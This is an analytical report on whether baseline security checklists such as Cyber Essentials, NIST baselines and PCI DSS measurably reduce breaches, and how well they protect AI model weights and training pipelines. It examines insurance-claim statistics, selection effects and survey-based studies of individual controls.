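# Do baseline security checklists measurably protect AI model weights and training pipelines?

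## What baseline checklists and AI pipelines are

A baseline security checklist is a fixed list of security measures, called baseline controls, that every organisation in scope should have, whatever its particular risks. Typical controls are prompt software updates and multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. An organisation either assesses itself against the list or pays an auditor to do so, and in some schemes it then receives a certificate it can show customers.

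Companies that develop AI models have laptops, email accounts and cloud services like any other firm, so these lists apply to them too. Unlike most firms, they also hold model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and knows the model's architecture can run the model. The standard checklists were written mostly for ordinary offices, and it is an open question whether they measurably lower the chance that someone steals a model's weights or tampers with its training.

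Engineers also use "checklist" in a narrower sense. *National Checklist Program for IT Products* (Quinn and Heiserman, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a security configuration checklist as a set of instructions for setting up a single IT product securely and verifying the result. An administrator might use one to lock down a particular operating system, whereas a baseline covers a whole organisation.

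### The five controls of Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a certification scheme that the UK government launched in June 2014. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, owns the requirements, and a company called IASME runs the certification. The scheme began with a request from industry to identify the controls that really mattered. Government analysts had been investigating attacks on several large organisations. Chris Ensor, an NCSC deputy director, recalls in the NCSC brochure *Cyber Essentials* that a capable attacker had penetrated each one with techniques that were "far from cutting edge". One or more of five controls would have stopped those attacks from progressing.

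The team then settled on a threat model, which is a statement of the attacks that a defence should stop: an attack from the internet using publicly known tools. Outside experts proposed many further controls. The team tested each proposal by whether it would make a tangible difference against that threat model, and bore in mind that every addition would make the scheme harder and more expensive to follow. It kept the original five. The current requirements, in NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), are these:

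- Firewalls filter traffic between the internet and an organisation's devices. Every device in scope needs one. It must block unauthenticated incoming connections by default, and an authorised person must approve and document each exception.
- Secure configuration means switching off or tightening whatever a system does not need, which engineers call hardening. Staff must remove unused accounts and software, change default passwords, and disable any feature that launches files without the user's permission.
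- Security update management, or patching, requires software that its vendor still supports. Staff must install an update within 14 days of release if it fixes a flaw that the vendor rates critical or high-risk, or one that scores 7 or more out of 10 on the industry's severity scale. The same deadline applies if the vendor gives no severity at all.
- User access control limits accounts to authorised people and to what their jobs require. Logins to cloud services must always use MFA. Administrators need a separate account for administrative work, with no email or web browsing on it, and the organisation must withdraw access when someone leaves.
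- Malware protection means either anti-malware software or a rule that only approved, digitally signed applications can run.

An organisation can certify all of its IT or only a separately managed part, if it justifies the exclusion to its assessor. Cloud services that hold its data are always in scope. An AI company that owns its training cluster could therefore, in principle, manage the cluster separately, exclude it and still hold a certificate, while a company that rents its cluster from a cloud provider could not. The scheme does not cover custom-built parts of web applications or laptops that belong to outside contractors, although the organisation must still make sure those laptops have the right settings. NCSC strongly recommends backups but does not require them.

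The threat model is defined by attack methods, regardless of who the attacker is. It includes a state intelligence service that breaks in through an unpatched server with a tool anyone can download, but not the same service using a flaw that nobody else knows about. The UK government's overview, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, credits the scheme with helping to protect against "almost all cyber threats", which is true only if one counts attacks by number. Most attacks are crude, but those that worry the developer of a leading AI model may not be.

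However, crude methods also work on important targets. Richard Horne, the centre's chief executive, told the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in 2026 that far too many significant incidents are still possible "because the fundamentals are not in place". RUSI's account of the lecture, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, also reports his estimate that about three quarters of the 200-odd incidents affecting critical UK infrastructure in the year to May 2026 had links to states. These remarks make it unwise to dismiss the basics as a defence against amateurs only, although they do not establish that states usually get in through missing basics.

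### Larger baselines and risk-based frameworks

Other baselines are much longer. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) sorts controls from the agency's large catalogue into three sets, for low-impact, moderate-impact and high-impact systems. US federal agencies must use them, and anyone else may. The agency that owns a system rates the harm that would follow from losing each of confidentiality, integrity (meaning that nobody has improperly changed the data) and availability, and the highest of the three ratings decides the baseline. A server holding model weights would therefore take the high baseline on confidentiality alone, even if a week offline would do little harm. The high baseline has 370 entries, according to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, an online browser for the catalogue.

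NIST's baselines are long, but the agency lists some conditions they do not address, including insider threats and "advanced persistent threats", the usual term for well-resourced attackers who gain long-term access to a network. Where either threat is present, NIST expects an organisation to need additional controls. A developer of leading AI models has reason to assume it faces both, so even the high baseline is only a starting point.

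The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, publishes 153 safeguards, divided into three cumulative groups. The first group contains 56 safeguards, which CIS treats as the minimum for every enterprise, and aims to stop "general, non-targeted attacks". CIS describes the typical user of this group as a small or medium-sized business with limited security expertise, whose sensitive data are mainly employee and financial records. An AI laboratory fits almost none of that description, though it would still benefit from the 56 safeguards.

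Under a risk-based framework, unlike a baseline checklist, the organisation works out what could go wrong and chooses its own measures, and an assessor judges whether it has achieved certain outcomes. The UK's framework for essential services, NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0*, has 41 such outcomes, and assessing them relies mainly on expert judgement. It lists choosing security measures from a catalogue without considering what they contribute as a sign of poor risk management. The US counterpart is the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, which NIST (2024) describes as a taxonomy of high-level outcomes that does not prescribe how to achieve them. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, NIST answers "No" to whether the framework is a recommended checklist for all organisations.

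Baseline and risk-based approaches overlap, since NIST expects users of its baselines to tailor them by adding, replacing or removing controls with a documented reason. But baselines are easier to test. Two firms with the same Cyber Essentials certificate have, at least on paper, the same five controls, so a researcher can compare them with firms that lack the certificate. Two firms that follow the Cybersecurity Framework may have done quite different things, and NIST leaves it to users to decide how to measure that framework's effectiveness. Even so, risk-based methods probably suit an AI developer better.

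### From training data to deployed model

An AI pipeline is the chain from data collection through the training code, computing cluster and stored checkpoints to the deployed model. At each stage, an attacker may copy something valuable or poison the model, which means altering something so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants.

Developers scrape much of their training data from public websites or buy it from commercial suppliers. RAND (2024), a US research organisation's study of how to protect model weights, points out that developers have less exclusive control over such data. A public web page contains little worth stealing, though the filtered and labelled collection that a developer builds from many pages is valuable. Alteration is a harder problem, because an attacker can edit a public page before the developer collects it. Firewalls and patches don't prevent this,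 since the attacker never touches the developer's network.

The next assets are the training code and the model's architecture, which is the structure a developer fixes before training begins. RAND considers the architecture harder to secure than the weights because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize and many people need to know it to do their jobs. Attackers can also alter the code. Training programs depend on many outside software libraries, and a hostile change to one of them runs with the training job's access.

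The training job runs on a computing cluster, where it reads the data and writes the weights. An attacker with administrator rights there can copy either or change the job itself. Baseline controls are directly relevant because attackers can get such rights through stolen passwords and unpatched servers, but the controls do not always suit a cluster. In Cyber Essentials, the anti-malware option covers only Windows and macOS, so a Linux server, the usual kind in a training cluster, has to meet the malware control by running only approved and signed applications, which is awkward for researchers who write new code every day.

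During a long training run, the cluster saves copies of the current weights, called checkpoints, so that training can resume after a fault. Checkpoints saved late in the run are nearly finished models. A developer may keep dozens of these late checkpoints on shared storage, and an attacker needs to copy only one. An attacker who can write to the storage could instead replace a checkpoint with a doctored version, and training would then continue from it.

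The deployed model runs on servers that need the weights to answer customers' requests. These servers must stay online, which limits how far a developer can isolate them. An attacker can also copy the model's abilities without touching the weights, by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports a flaw that the security company Xint found in OpenAI's compaction, the process that condenses a long session. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces, the record of a model's intermediate steps, from one model to another, which could make it cheaper to distil a rival. Someone who exploits this kind of weakness may log in as an ordinary customer with MFA switched on.

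### Model weights and why their theft is permanent

Model weights are a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Together they encode what the model can do. In 2024, RAND put the weights of leading models at terabytes in size, large enough that copying them is easier to notice or prevent than copying a short document.

Weights are an attractive target because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Reproducing the weights also requires the data and the algorithms, while a thief needs only the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running a model at under $0.005 per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). At that price, a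 thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens for the estimated cost of training GPT-4.

The theft of model weights cannot be undone, because the thief has a copy. A company can change leaked passwords or patch a flaw after an intrusion, but a developer cannot remotely change stolen weights or verify that the thief has deleted them. Training a better model leaves the stolen one working as before, and the thief can run it without the restrictions and monitoring that the developer applies to its customers. In 2024, RAND counted one such permanent leak of a leading model, and perhaps two, based on press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. A stolen copy loses value as newer models overtake it, but that doesn't help in the first months, when it is worth the most.

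Backups are among the best defences against ransomware because a company with a clean copy can restore its files. They do nothing to stop an attacker from copying model weights, and each backup of a checkpoint is another copy to protect. An alarm that goes off only after the weights have been copied out is also of little use.

### From an adopted control to fewer incidents

To reduce incidents, an organisation must do more than buy a certificate. It must adopt the control, install it, and keep it working on every system that matters. The control must also block a step that attackers use, and incidents will not fall if attackers find another way in.

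Adoption is the easiest condition to count. Muncaster (2026), in *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low*, reports a record 61,430 certificates, up 20% on the year before. Installation is harder to verify. According to the NCSC's current web page, *Cyber Essentials*, an organisation seeking the basic certificate completes a questionnaire, a board member signs it off, and an assessor marks the answers. The more expensive Plus level adds independent technical tests of whether the controls work in practice. The NCSC reports that 11,950 of the 49,248 certificates in the year to March 2025 were at the Plus level. The rest, about three quarters, relied mainly on organisations' own answers.

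The control also has to keep working, and small lapses add up. Suppose a company has 100 servers and each has a 99% chance of being properly configured on a given day. If the lapses are independent, the chance that all 100 are in order is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. An attacker who can probe every server will find a gap on nearly two days out of three, even though the company could truthfully report 99% compliance. Full compliance leaves gaps too. If a vendor releases a critical update every month and the company installs each one on the fourteenth day, its servers are exposed to a published flaw for 168 days a year, or 46% of the time. Quinn and Heiserman say more generally that a checklist does not remove the need for ongoing maintenance, and they advise organisations to monitor settings continuously.

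Whether a control blocks a step that attackers use depends on the target. MFA blocks an attacker who has only a researcher's stolen password, but not a malicious researcher or someone who edits a public web page that will end up in the training data. Even a well-chosen control may only push a patient attacker to another route. Untargeted criminals tend to move on to an easier victim, so a control that works well against them may work much less well against someone who wants a particular model.

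Showing that a checklist provides measurable protection requires an outcome, such as breaches, insurance claims or confirmed thefts, and a comparison with similar firms that lack the certificate. The number of certificates issued and the 1.1% failure rate that NCSC reports for Cyber Essentials applicants are not outcomes. Finding similar firms is difficult because those that volunteer for certification may have been more careful to begin with. A difference caused by who joined the group, rather than by the controls, is a selection effect. The best-known figure for the scheme, 92% fewer insurance claims among organisations with the controls in place, compares outcomes but does not by itself rule out this effect. NCSC and its partner also revise the controls every year, as IASME's *Upcoming Changes to the Cyber Essentials scheme* (2025) explains, so a study that covers several years evaluates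 several slightly different checklists.

Finally, there must be enough events to tell an effect from luck. Among many thousands of small businesses, breaches are common enough to count. But if ten AI developers each had a 2% chance per year of having their weights stolen, we would expect only one theft in five years. A checklist that halved the risk would reduce the expected number to half a theft, and nobody could tell the difference from the record. The record may also be incomplete. Businesses notice ransomware because it stops their work, but a thief who copies a checkpoint leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed.

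## Whether organisations that follow a checklist suffer fewer breaches

Breaches are common enough among ordinary businesses that researchers can compare firms that follow a checklist with firms that do not. The best-known result is a 92% reduction in insurance claims among organisations with Cyber Essentials. Other researchers have checked the scheme's five controls against known software flaws, and economists have compared Israeli firms that took different precautions. Most of this evidence points to a real benefit, but none of it comes from an experiment, and the benefit's size is much less certain than it appears from the 92% figure.

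### The 92% figure

*A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a November 2024 article by Anne W, head of industry assurance at NCSC, attributes the 92% figure to data from the provider of the free cyber insurance that smaller organisations can get with a Cyber Essentials certificate. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK government, sets out the policy's terms. An organisation qualifies if it certifies all of its IT, has its legal home in the UK and turns over less than £20 million a year, and it must opt in. The policy covers losses up to £25,000. In the evaluation's survey of Cyber Essentials users, 76% of those with fewer than ten staff had taken the insurance, against 10% of those with 250 or more. The 92% therefore probably describes mostly very small businesses, and any leading AI developer earns far too much to qualify for the insurance.

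The comparison group is harder to identify. Pye Tait Consulting describes it only for an earlier official figure of 80% fewer claims, which NCSC based on data from 2022. That figure compares certified organisations with uncertified ones that held the same insurance policy. Using a single policy is sensible because the same rules then determine what counts as a claim for both groups. But certified firms get the policy free, so uncertified firms must have obtained it some other way, presumably by paying. Firms that pay for cyber insurance may do so because they expect trouble, and they are more likely to remember that they have it. A five-person company that got free cover by ticking a box may never think to claim. Both possibilities would widen the gap in claims even if the controls had stopped no attacks.

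The official figure has also risen quickly. NCSC (2022) reported that certified small and medium-sized businesses were 60% less likely to need to claim. The 80% figure followed a year later, and in September 2024 IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) gave 92%. Certified firms therefore went from making 40% as many claims as the comparison group to making 8% as many, a fivefold improvement in about two years. The five controls stayed the same, with only yearly revisions to the detailed requirements, so they are unlikely to have become five times more effective. More likely, the mix of insured firms changed, or there are so few claims that a handful can change the percentage substantially.

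Outsiders cannot tell which, because these statements give a percentage without the number of firms or claims behind it. The government may not know either. In an older answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary questions, ministers said they did not hold the number of payouts because the insurance is a commercial arrangement. In December 2025, a technology minister told Parliament that the government knows which organisations hold a certificate but has no data on whether they reported an incident (Narayan 2025, *Cybercrime*). He still gave the 92% as the reason for his confidence in the controls.

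Even a perfect comparison of insurance claims would not measure breaches, because a company claims only when it has noticed an attack and lost money. The 92% figure therefore has little bearing on the unnoticed copying of model weights. The government has nonetheless treated it as settling the question. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a ministerial speech of October 2024, Clark cited the figure and said "we can now prove" that the scheme improves security.

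### How careful firms can make a checklist look effective

Suppose that there are two kinds of firm. Careful firms claim on their insurance at a rate of 0.5% a year, and careless firms at 3%. Suppose also that certification has no effect on either, but that careful firms are much keener to certify, so that they make up 90% of certified firms and only 20% of the rest. (All of these numbers are invented.)

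In a hypothetical group of 10,000 certified firms, the 9,000 careful ones make 45 claims in a year and the 1,000 careless ones make 30, for a total of 75, or 0.75%. Among 10,000 uncertified firms, the 2,000 careful ones make 10 claims and the 8,000 careless ones make 240, for a total of 250, or 2.5%. The certified firms make 70% fewer claims even though the certificate has no effect. This is a selection effect, and collecting data on more firms would not remove it.

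With this mix of firms, selection could not account for the whole 92%. Even if careful firms never claimed, the certified group would still make 30 claims against 240 for the uncertified group, which is 87.5% fewer. Selection alone could produce 92% only if almost all certified firms were careful and almost all uncertified firms were careless. To produce the official figure in the example, certification itself would have to cut the certified group's claims from 75 to 20, a real reduction of 73%. If holders of the free policy also claimed only half as often as paying customers after the same attack, a real reduction of 47% would be enough. The true numbers are unknown, but these illustrations suggest that the 92% probably reflects some real protection and overstates it considerably.

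There is good reason to think certified firms differ from others in the way the example supposes. Pye Tait Consulting asked Cyber Essentials users how far they would have put each of the five controls in place without the scheme, on a scale of 1 to 10, and the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2. The consultants warn that some respondents may have overstated their answers, and that users may have been more security-minded to begin with. Among users, 26% also held ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, compared with 11% of organisations that had never had a Cyber Essentials certificate. One certified company, the lighting manufacturer Marl International, found during its self-assessment that it already met about 90% of the requirements.

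Other facts point the other way. Users' most common reason for first getting certified, given by 35%, was that a government contract required it, and a firm that certifies to win a contract need not be especially careful. Pye Tait Consulting also cites a 2023 government survey in which 20% of businesses, and 61% of large ones, reported following all five controls, far more than hold certificates. If those reports are accurate, many uncertified firms use the controls, so comparing them with certified firms will understate how much the controls help.

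Certification can also reveal gaps that nobody had noticed. A large private company told the consultants that Cyber Essentials had alerted it to 500 or 600 machines near the end of their supported life that no one had been keeping track of. At Marl, the outside assessor for the Plus level found faults that the company then fixed. These are anecdotes from satisfied customers, but the mechanism is plausible, and a fast-growing AI developer is the sort of organisation that might lose track of old servers.

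### What the government's evaluation measured

Pye Tait Consulting's report, the official impact evaluation of the scheme, mostly measures opinion. The consultants surveyed 606 current and former users and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Of the users, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats, and 91% said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected in an attack. Organisations that had never certified were similarly confident about their own security. The consultants attributed this to overconfidence among the uncertified, which may be right, but the users may be overconfident too.

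The two groups were not closely comparable. Certification companies passed the survey link to their own clients, so nobody knows how many received it or how those who replied differed from the rest. For the other group, callers telephoned 8,845 organisations to get 491 interviews. The consultants weighted the answers by organisation size and UK nation, but lacked the means to match firms in more detail. They had considered questioning firms before certification and again at least a year afterwards, which would have accounted for fixed differences between careful and careless firms, but chose the comparison group partly because it was quicker.

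They also decided not to count attacks, because many organisations never experience a successful one and those that do may not admit it. The closest they came was asking 315 users whether incidents had fallen since they began using Cyber Essentials to manage supplier risk. Only 8% had noticed a reduction, 35% had not, and 57% found it too hard to say. Yet on the day the government published the evaluation, Clark said in a speech that organisations which require the certificate from third parties are known to have fewer third-party incidents. IASME offers one supporting case. St James's Place, a wealth manager that requires the Plus level across its network of partner firms, reported a reduction in incidents of around 80%. IASME's summary gives no dates, counts or comparison group, and a company that imposes such a rule has probably also tightened its security in other ways.

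Among 53 surveyed organisations that held ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five controls. A certificate for managing security well does not guarantee that the basics are in place, so an AI developer with several management certificates may still benefit from a simple checklist.

Low uptake makes all of these comparisons harder. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI told the outlet that such low participation makes it hard to know whether the scheme is value for money. Numbers have since grown, and DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) gives 46,245 basic certificates for the year to June 2026, but that is still only about 0.8% of the 5.7 million small and medium-sized businesses Muncaster uses for comparison.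 Coverage also varies with size, from 0.2% of the smallest firms to 31% of large ones in the 2023 figures quoted by Pye Tait Consulting. Certified organisations are therefore unlikely to be typical. Muncaster also reports that nearly three quarters of the latest basic certificates were renewals, so the group consists largely of firms that had already passed once and thought it worth doing again.

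DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) announces a 75% discount on certification for small and medium-sized firms. If the discount attracts firms that would not otherwise have certified, and their claims turn out as low as those of earlier members, selection becomes a weaker explanation for the gap. Researchers could check this only if the insurer published claims by year of joining.

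### Checking the controls against known software flaws

Another way to avoid the selection problem is to ignore who holds a certificate and ask what the controls would stop. In *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (2019), Such, Ciholas and colleagues did this for four real small businesses: a finance company, a specialist scientific firm, a web developer and a hospitality business. They chose these after surveying 20 firms to see what was typical. They then drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from the 10,488 recorded in a public database over the two years before 2015. They used interviews and reviews of each firm's network and settings to work out which of the 200 applied to the equipment in use. They did not carry out any attacks, because small firms have no spare systems to test on. Two researchers independently judged whether the five controls would deal with each flaw.

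Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 applied to at least one of the firms. The researchers judged that the controls would fully mitigate 95 of these (69%), partly mitigate another 40 (29%) and not mitigate the other two. The results were similar across quite different businesses, with 62% to 72% of flaws fully mitigated in each. Full and partial mitigation together cover 98.5% of the flaws, a share that an earlier version of the research put at 99%. Pye Tait Consulting repeats the 99% as evidence of value for money, saying the controls can stop up to that share of vulnerabilities that originate on the internet.

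The 69% is a better guide than the 98.5% to what the controls achieve on their own. For 38 of the 40 partly mitigated flaws, protection depended on the software's maker releasing a fix, and until then an attacker who knows about the flaw can use it. The 98.5% therefore does not represent an equivalent reduction in breaches.

The study also gives each vulnerability the same weight, although attackers use some constantly and most hardly ever. A firm could close the other 135 flaws and still suffer a breach if attackers often used the remaining two. If attackers never used those two, the controls might work better than the percentage implies.

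The assessment also assumes almost perfect compliance, with every update installed correctly and on time, and compares this with having no controls. Most firms are somewhere in between. If a business already installs most updates within a month, moving to 14 days will help a little, but the study cannot show how much.

Finally, the researchers examined only attacks that exploit software flaws remotely with widely available tools. They excluded phishing (tricking staff with fake messages), malicious insiders and targeted attacks, which are some of the most worrying attacks for an AI developer. Access control came last among the five in their ranking because the sample left out attacks that use stolen passwords, so the ranking doesn't show that MFA matters least.

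The web developer had to keep many versions of many browsers, including old ones, to test its customers' sites, so it accumulated the flaws of all of them. The checklist could only partly reduce this attack surface because the work required those browsers. AI researchers who need to try new software libraries every week are in much the same position.

### The Israeli survey

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (Gandal, Moore and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest evidence on actual incidents. It uses a survey that Israel's National Cyber Directorate and statistics bureau ran in 2020 and 2021. The survey went to 2,500 private firms with more than ten employees, which were legally required to answer, and 2,020 did. Firms reported whether they used each of 20 precautions and whether they had had to handle any cyber attacks in the past 12 months.

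The economists looked at the number of precautions, and also at whether a firm used all of six basic ones:

- a strong password policy
- keeping systems up to date
- two-factor authentication
- software that detects malware on computers and servers
- operating systems and applications that the manufacturer still supports
- encryption of data, files and email.

Apart from encryption, these overlap heavily with Cyber Essentials.

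About 56% of the firms with all six precautions had to handle an attack, compared with 40% of the others (both figures are calculated from the rates and numbers of firms that the economists published). This is probably because many firms buy security after an attack, and because the firms that attract attackers, such as large companies with high revenues, also tend to spend more on protection. A simple comparison cannot separate these factors from any effect of the precautions themselves.

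To get around this, the economists used an instrumental variable. This is a third factor that affects how many precautions a firm takes but has no other connection with whether it suffers an incident. Differences in precautions that come from this factor can't be a reaction to an earlier attack, so they are safe to compare. The instrument here was whether the firm had fully implemented a guidance document of more than 140 pages that the directorate published in June 2017, well before the period the survey asked about. The analysis covers the 993 firms that knew about the guidance, of which 384 said that they had implemented it in full. They fall into four groups:

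| | Implemented the guidance in full | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Use all six precautions | 174 firms, 47% had an incident | 188 firms, 65% had an incident |
| Use fewer than six | 210 firms, 38% had an incident | 421 firms, 41% had an incident |

This table allows a rough estimate. Among firms that implemented the guidance, 45% used all six precautions and 42% had an incident. Among firms that did not, 31% used all six and 48% had an incident. Use of all six was therefore about 14 percentage points higher in the implementing firms, and the incident rate was about 6 points lower. If the extra use of the precautions explains the whole difference in incidents, and the effect scales proportionally, going from no firms using all six to every firm using them would lower the incident rate by about 44 points.

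The economists' own calculation also adjusts for size, revenue, industry and internet use, and gives a difference of 38 points. This figure is for the firms most at risk, which have at least 250 employees, annual revenue above 400 million shekels, online sales and cloud services. For these firms, using all six precautions lowers the chance of having to handle an incident from 80% to 42%. When the measure is instead the number of precautions used, going from 13 to 18 out of 20 lowers the chance from 81% to 58%, or 23 points. Firms without all six precautions use 13 on average, and firms with them use 18, so the two calculations give different estimates for roughly the same change.

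The rough calculation is valid only if implementing the guidance reduces incidents solely through the precautions that the economists measured. A firm that works through 140 pages of security advice has probably also done other things, such as training its staff or planning how to respond to an attack. The economists interpret the instrument as a sign of "vigilance" and argue that, because attackers cannot observe how vigilant a firm is, vigilance should not affect who gets attacked. That is reasonable, but vigilance can still affect whether an attack succeeds. If half of the 6-point difference came from other good habits, the estimated effect of the six precautions would also fall by half, to around 22 points.

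The top row of the table gives some reason to worry about this. All the firms in that row use the same six precautions, yet those that implemented the guidance had fewer incidents, 47% against 65%. The economists' explanation is that the implementing firms adopted the precautions before any attack, while many of the others adopted them in response to one. The implementing firms could equally have been better protected in ways that the six precautions do not capture. The survey doesn't record when each firm adopted each precaution, so its data can't show which explanation is right.

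Gandal and colleagues acknowledge that some firms may have implemented the guidance because of an attack. They show that this would make the precautions look less useful than they are, and therefore call their estimate conservative. But general vigilance would make the precautions look more useful than they are, so the estimate may not be conservative. Elsewhere they say they are testing whether a stronger overall security posture reduces incidents, not the effect of particular precautions, which is the safer reading. The results suggest that well-protected firms suffer fewer incidents, but they do not show that a poorly run firm could halve its risk by adding six items.

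The estimate is also imprecise. Its p-value is 0.09, meaning that if precautions made no difference, chance alone would produce an effect at least this large, in either direction, about 9% of the time. The usual threshold is 5%, and the result meets it only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that precautions do harm. A rough 95% range, calculated from the p-value, runs from a slight increase in incidents to their near disappearance. The model also subtracts the same 38 percentage points from every firm's risk, whatever its size. Only about 20% of small firms with low revenue and little internet presence had an incident, so the model would predict a risk below zero for them.

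Gandal and colleagues assume that a firm which "had to handle" an attack had suffered a successful one, but only about a tenth of those firms reported any harm, and some may have counted attacks that their software blocked. Broad questions tend to produce high numbers. For example, a 2026 survey by the security company ESET, which Muncaster reports, found that 49% of smaller UK firms had suffered an incident in the past year. Firms with good monitoring also notice more attacks, which would hide some of the benefit of precautions. However, the directorate that wrote the guidance also ran the survey that Gandal and colleagues used, and firms that wanted to tell it they had fully followed the guidance may have been less willing to admit to an attack, which would exaggerate the benefit.

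Still, this survey is more relevant to an AI developer than the insurance figures, because large, rich companies that depend on cloud services resemble one much more than a five-person business does. Taken at face value, the estimate means that such a company would have a 42% chance of having to handle an attack each year, even with all six precautions in place. Most of those attacks would do no lasting damage, but a developer that needs to keep its weights secret for years can't rely on that, because a single successful theft would end their secrecy.

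### When compliance is compulsory

A compulsory checklist ought to reduce the selection problem, since careless firms have to take part too. But firms still differ in how fully they comply, and careful firms are likely to comply more. The best-known compulsory checklist is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which the card industry imposes on businesses that handle card data.

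eWeek's *PCI-DSS Compliance Helps Prevent Data Breaches Despite IT Doubts* (2011) reports a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, with a security vendor as sponsor. Of the organisations that complied with the standard, 64% reported no breach of card data in the previous two years, against 38% of those that did not comply. Put the other way round, 36% of compliant firms and 62% of the others had a breach, a reduction of about 42%. That is far below the 92% for Cyber Essentials, though the two figures measure different things. The firms reported both their own compliance and their own breaches, and those able to comply with a demanding standard were probably better run anyway. Oddly, the respondents did not believe that the standard had made them more secure. Cyber Essentials users have the opposite attitude, believing strongly in their scheme without any count of breaches to go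 on, so opinion seems to be a poor guide in both cases.

The council that administers PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, argued that a fully compliant company cannot be breached, so any breached company must have been out of compliance (Vijayan, 2015). By that reasoning, no breach could count as evidence against the standard. Vijayan calls the argument circular but sees some support for it in preliminary results from the telecoms company Verizon, which reviewed three years of compliance assessments and found that no breached company had fully complied when it was breached.

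Finding that every breached company was non-compliant is weak evidence that compliance works unless we also know how many unbreached companies fully complied. Suppose that only one company in ten meets every requirement on a given day, and that compliance gives no protection. The chance that 20 breached companies would all be non-compliant is then 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. If only one company in twenty is fully compliant, the chance is about 36%. Investigators also examine a breached company much more thoroughly than assessors examine an unbreached one, and with hundreds of detailed settings to check, they will nearly always find a lapse. If a certified AI developer's weights were stolen, its certifier could likewise blame the theft on non-compliance, unless someone had recorded beforehand exactly which controls were working.

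## Which single controls reduce incidents, and by how much

Firms that cannot adopt a whole checklist at once, and governments deciding what to put on one, need to know which controls matter most. Insurers and academics have tried to find out by comparing the incident records of firms with and without a given control. Switching off whatever a system does not need and installing updates quickly do best in these comparisons, while MFA does worse than people generally expect. Nearly all of these comparisons share a weakness with those of whole checklists. Careful firms adopt more controls, so a firm's low incident rate may be due to its general care rather than to the control being studied.

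### How a 2024 review compared the controls

The fullest attempt to rank single controls is *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. It included only studies with evidence from real organisations facing real attackers. That excluded work such as the check of Cyber Essentials against 200 randomly chosen software flaws, because attackers only ever use about 5% of known flaws, according to an estimate cited in the review. Studies also had to examine security measures and count an outcome that matters to the whole organisation. Eighteen studies qualified, 11 from industry and seven from academia.

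These studies measured different outcomes. The industry studies typically counted insurance claims or ransomware attacks, while academic studies tended to count smaller signs of trouble, such as infected computers, which a security team may clean up before they do any damage. The reviewers extracted 128 variables, each with a number showing how strongly it related to the outcome. Because they could not sensibly average a claims ratio with an infection count, they grouped similar variables and looked for groups that repeatedly ranked near the top across studies.

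This method ranks factors without measuring the size of their effects, so it can show that attack surface usually predicts incidents better than MFA does, but not what share of incidents a smaller attack surface would prevent. It also ranks only what researchers have measured. Most of the studies rely on scans from outside a firm's network, which show little beyond web and mail servers. The reviewers call this a searchlight effect, but point out that attackers see the same systems. That is true of attackers looking for a way in, but stealing model weights also involves steps inside the network. An outside scan cannot show, for example, whether a junior researcher's account can read the checkpoint storage.

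### Why attack surface and patching came out on top

Attack surface, meaning all the points where someone can attack a system, was the strongest predictor of incidents. It partly reflects a firm's size, which the firm can reduce only by doing less business. In one academic study of companies that host websites for many customers, the number of internet addresses and domains each company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. The reinsurance broker GallagherRe similarly found that revenue predicted claims better than anything else.

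A firm can reduce its number of open ports, the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections. A study of the networks of very large US companies found more signs of compromise at those with more open ports. Organisations that offered risky services to the internet were also more likely to have machines hijacked by criminals. Insurance data support these findings, since hardening showed the largest effect of any control that the broker Marsh tested. The reviewers acknowledge that these are different interventions under one label, so a firm cannot tell from this evidence which service to switch off first.

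Patching speed came second. GallagherRe found it was the best predictor among the technical variables it tested. In a study by Marsh and the scanning company BitSight, it ranked behind only BitSight's overall security score, which itself includes patching speed. The insurer Coalition found that customers with one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim, and that those running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely. Fast patching can't protect unsupported software, because it no longer receives updates.

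Both results make technical sense, because an attacker who scans the internet for victims needs a reachable service with a known flaw. Closing the service prevents the attack, and patching it quickly shortens the time in which the attack is possible. But patching speed also reflects how well a firm runs its IT in general. A firm with an accurate server inventory and enough staff to maintain its servers will patch quickly and avoid many other mistakes, so some of the apparent benefit of patching probably comes from good IT management.

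Insurers also found that claim rates differ widely between products, which checklists rarely name. At-Bay, a US insurer, recorded a claim rate of 0.19% among customers that ran Microsoft's email server themselves, 0.14% among those using Microsoft's cloud email, and 0.07% among those using Google's. Coalition found that organisations with an internet-facing device from Fortinet, which makes virtual private networks (VPNs), were three times as likely to claim. VPNs are meant to improve security by giving staff an encrypted connection to the office network, but anyone on the internet can reach the device that provides the connection.

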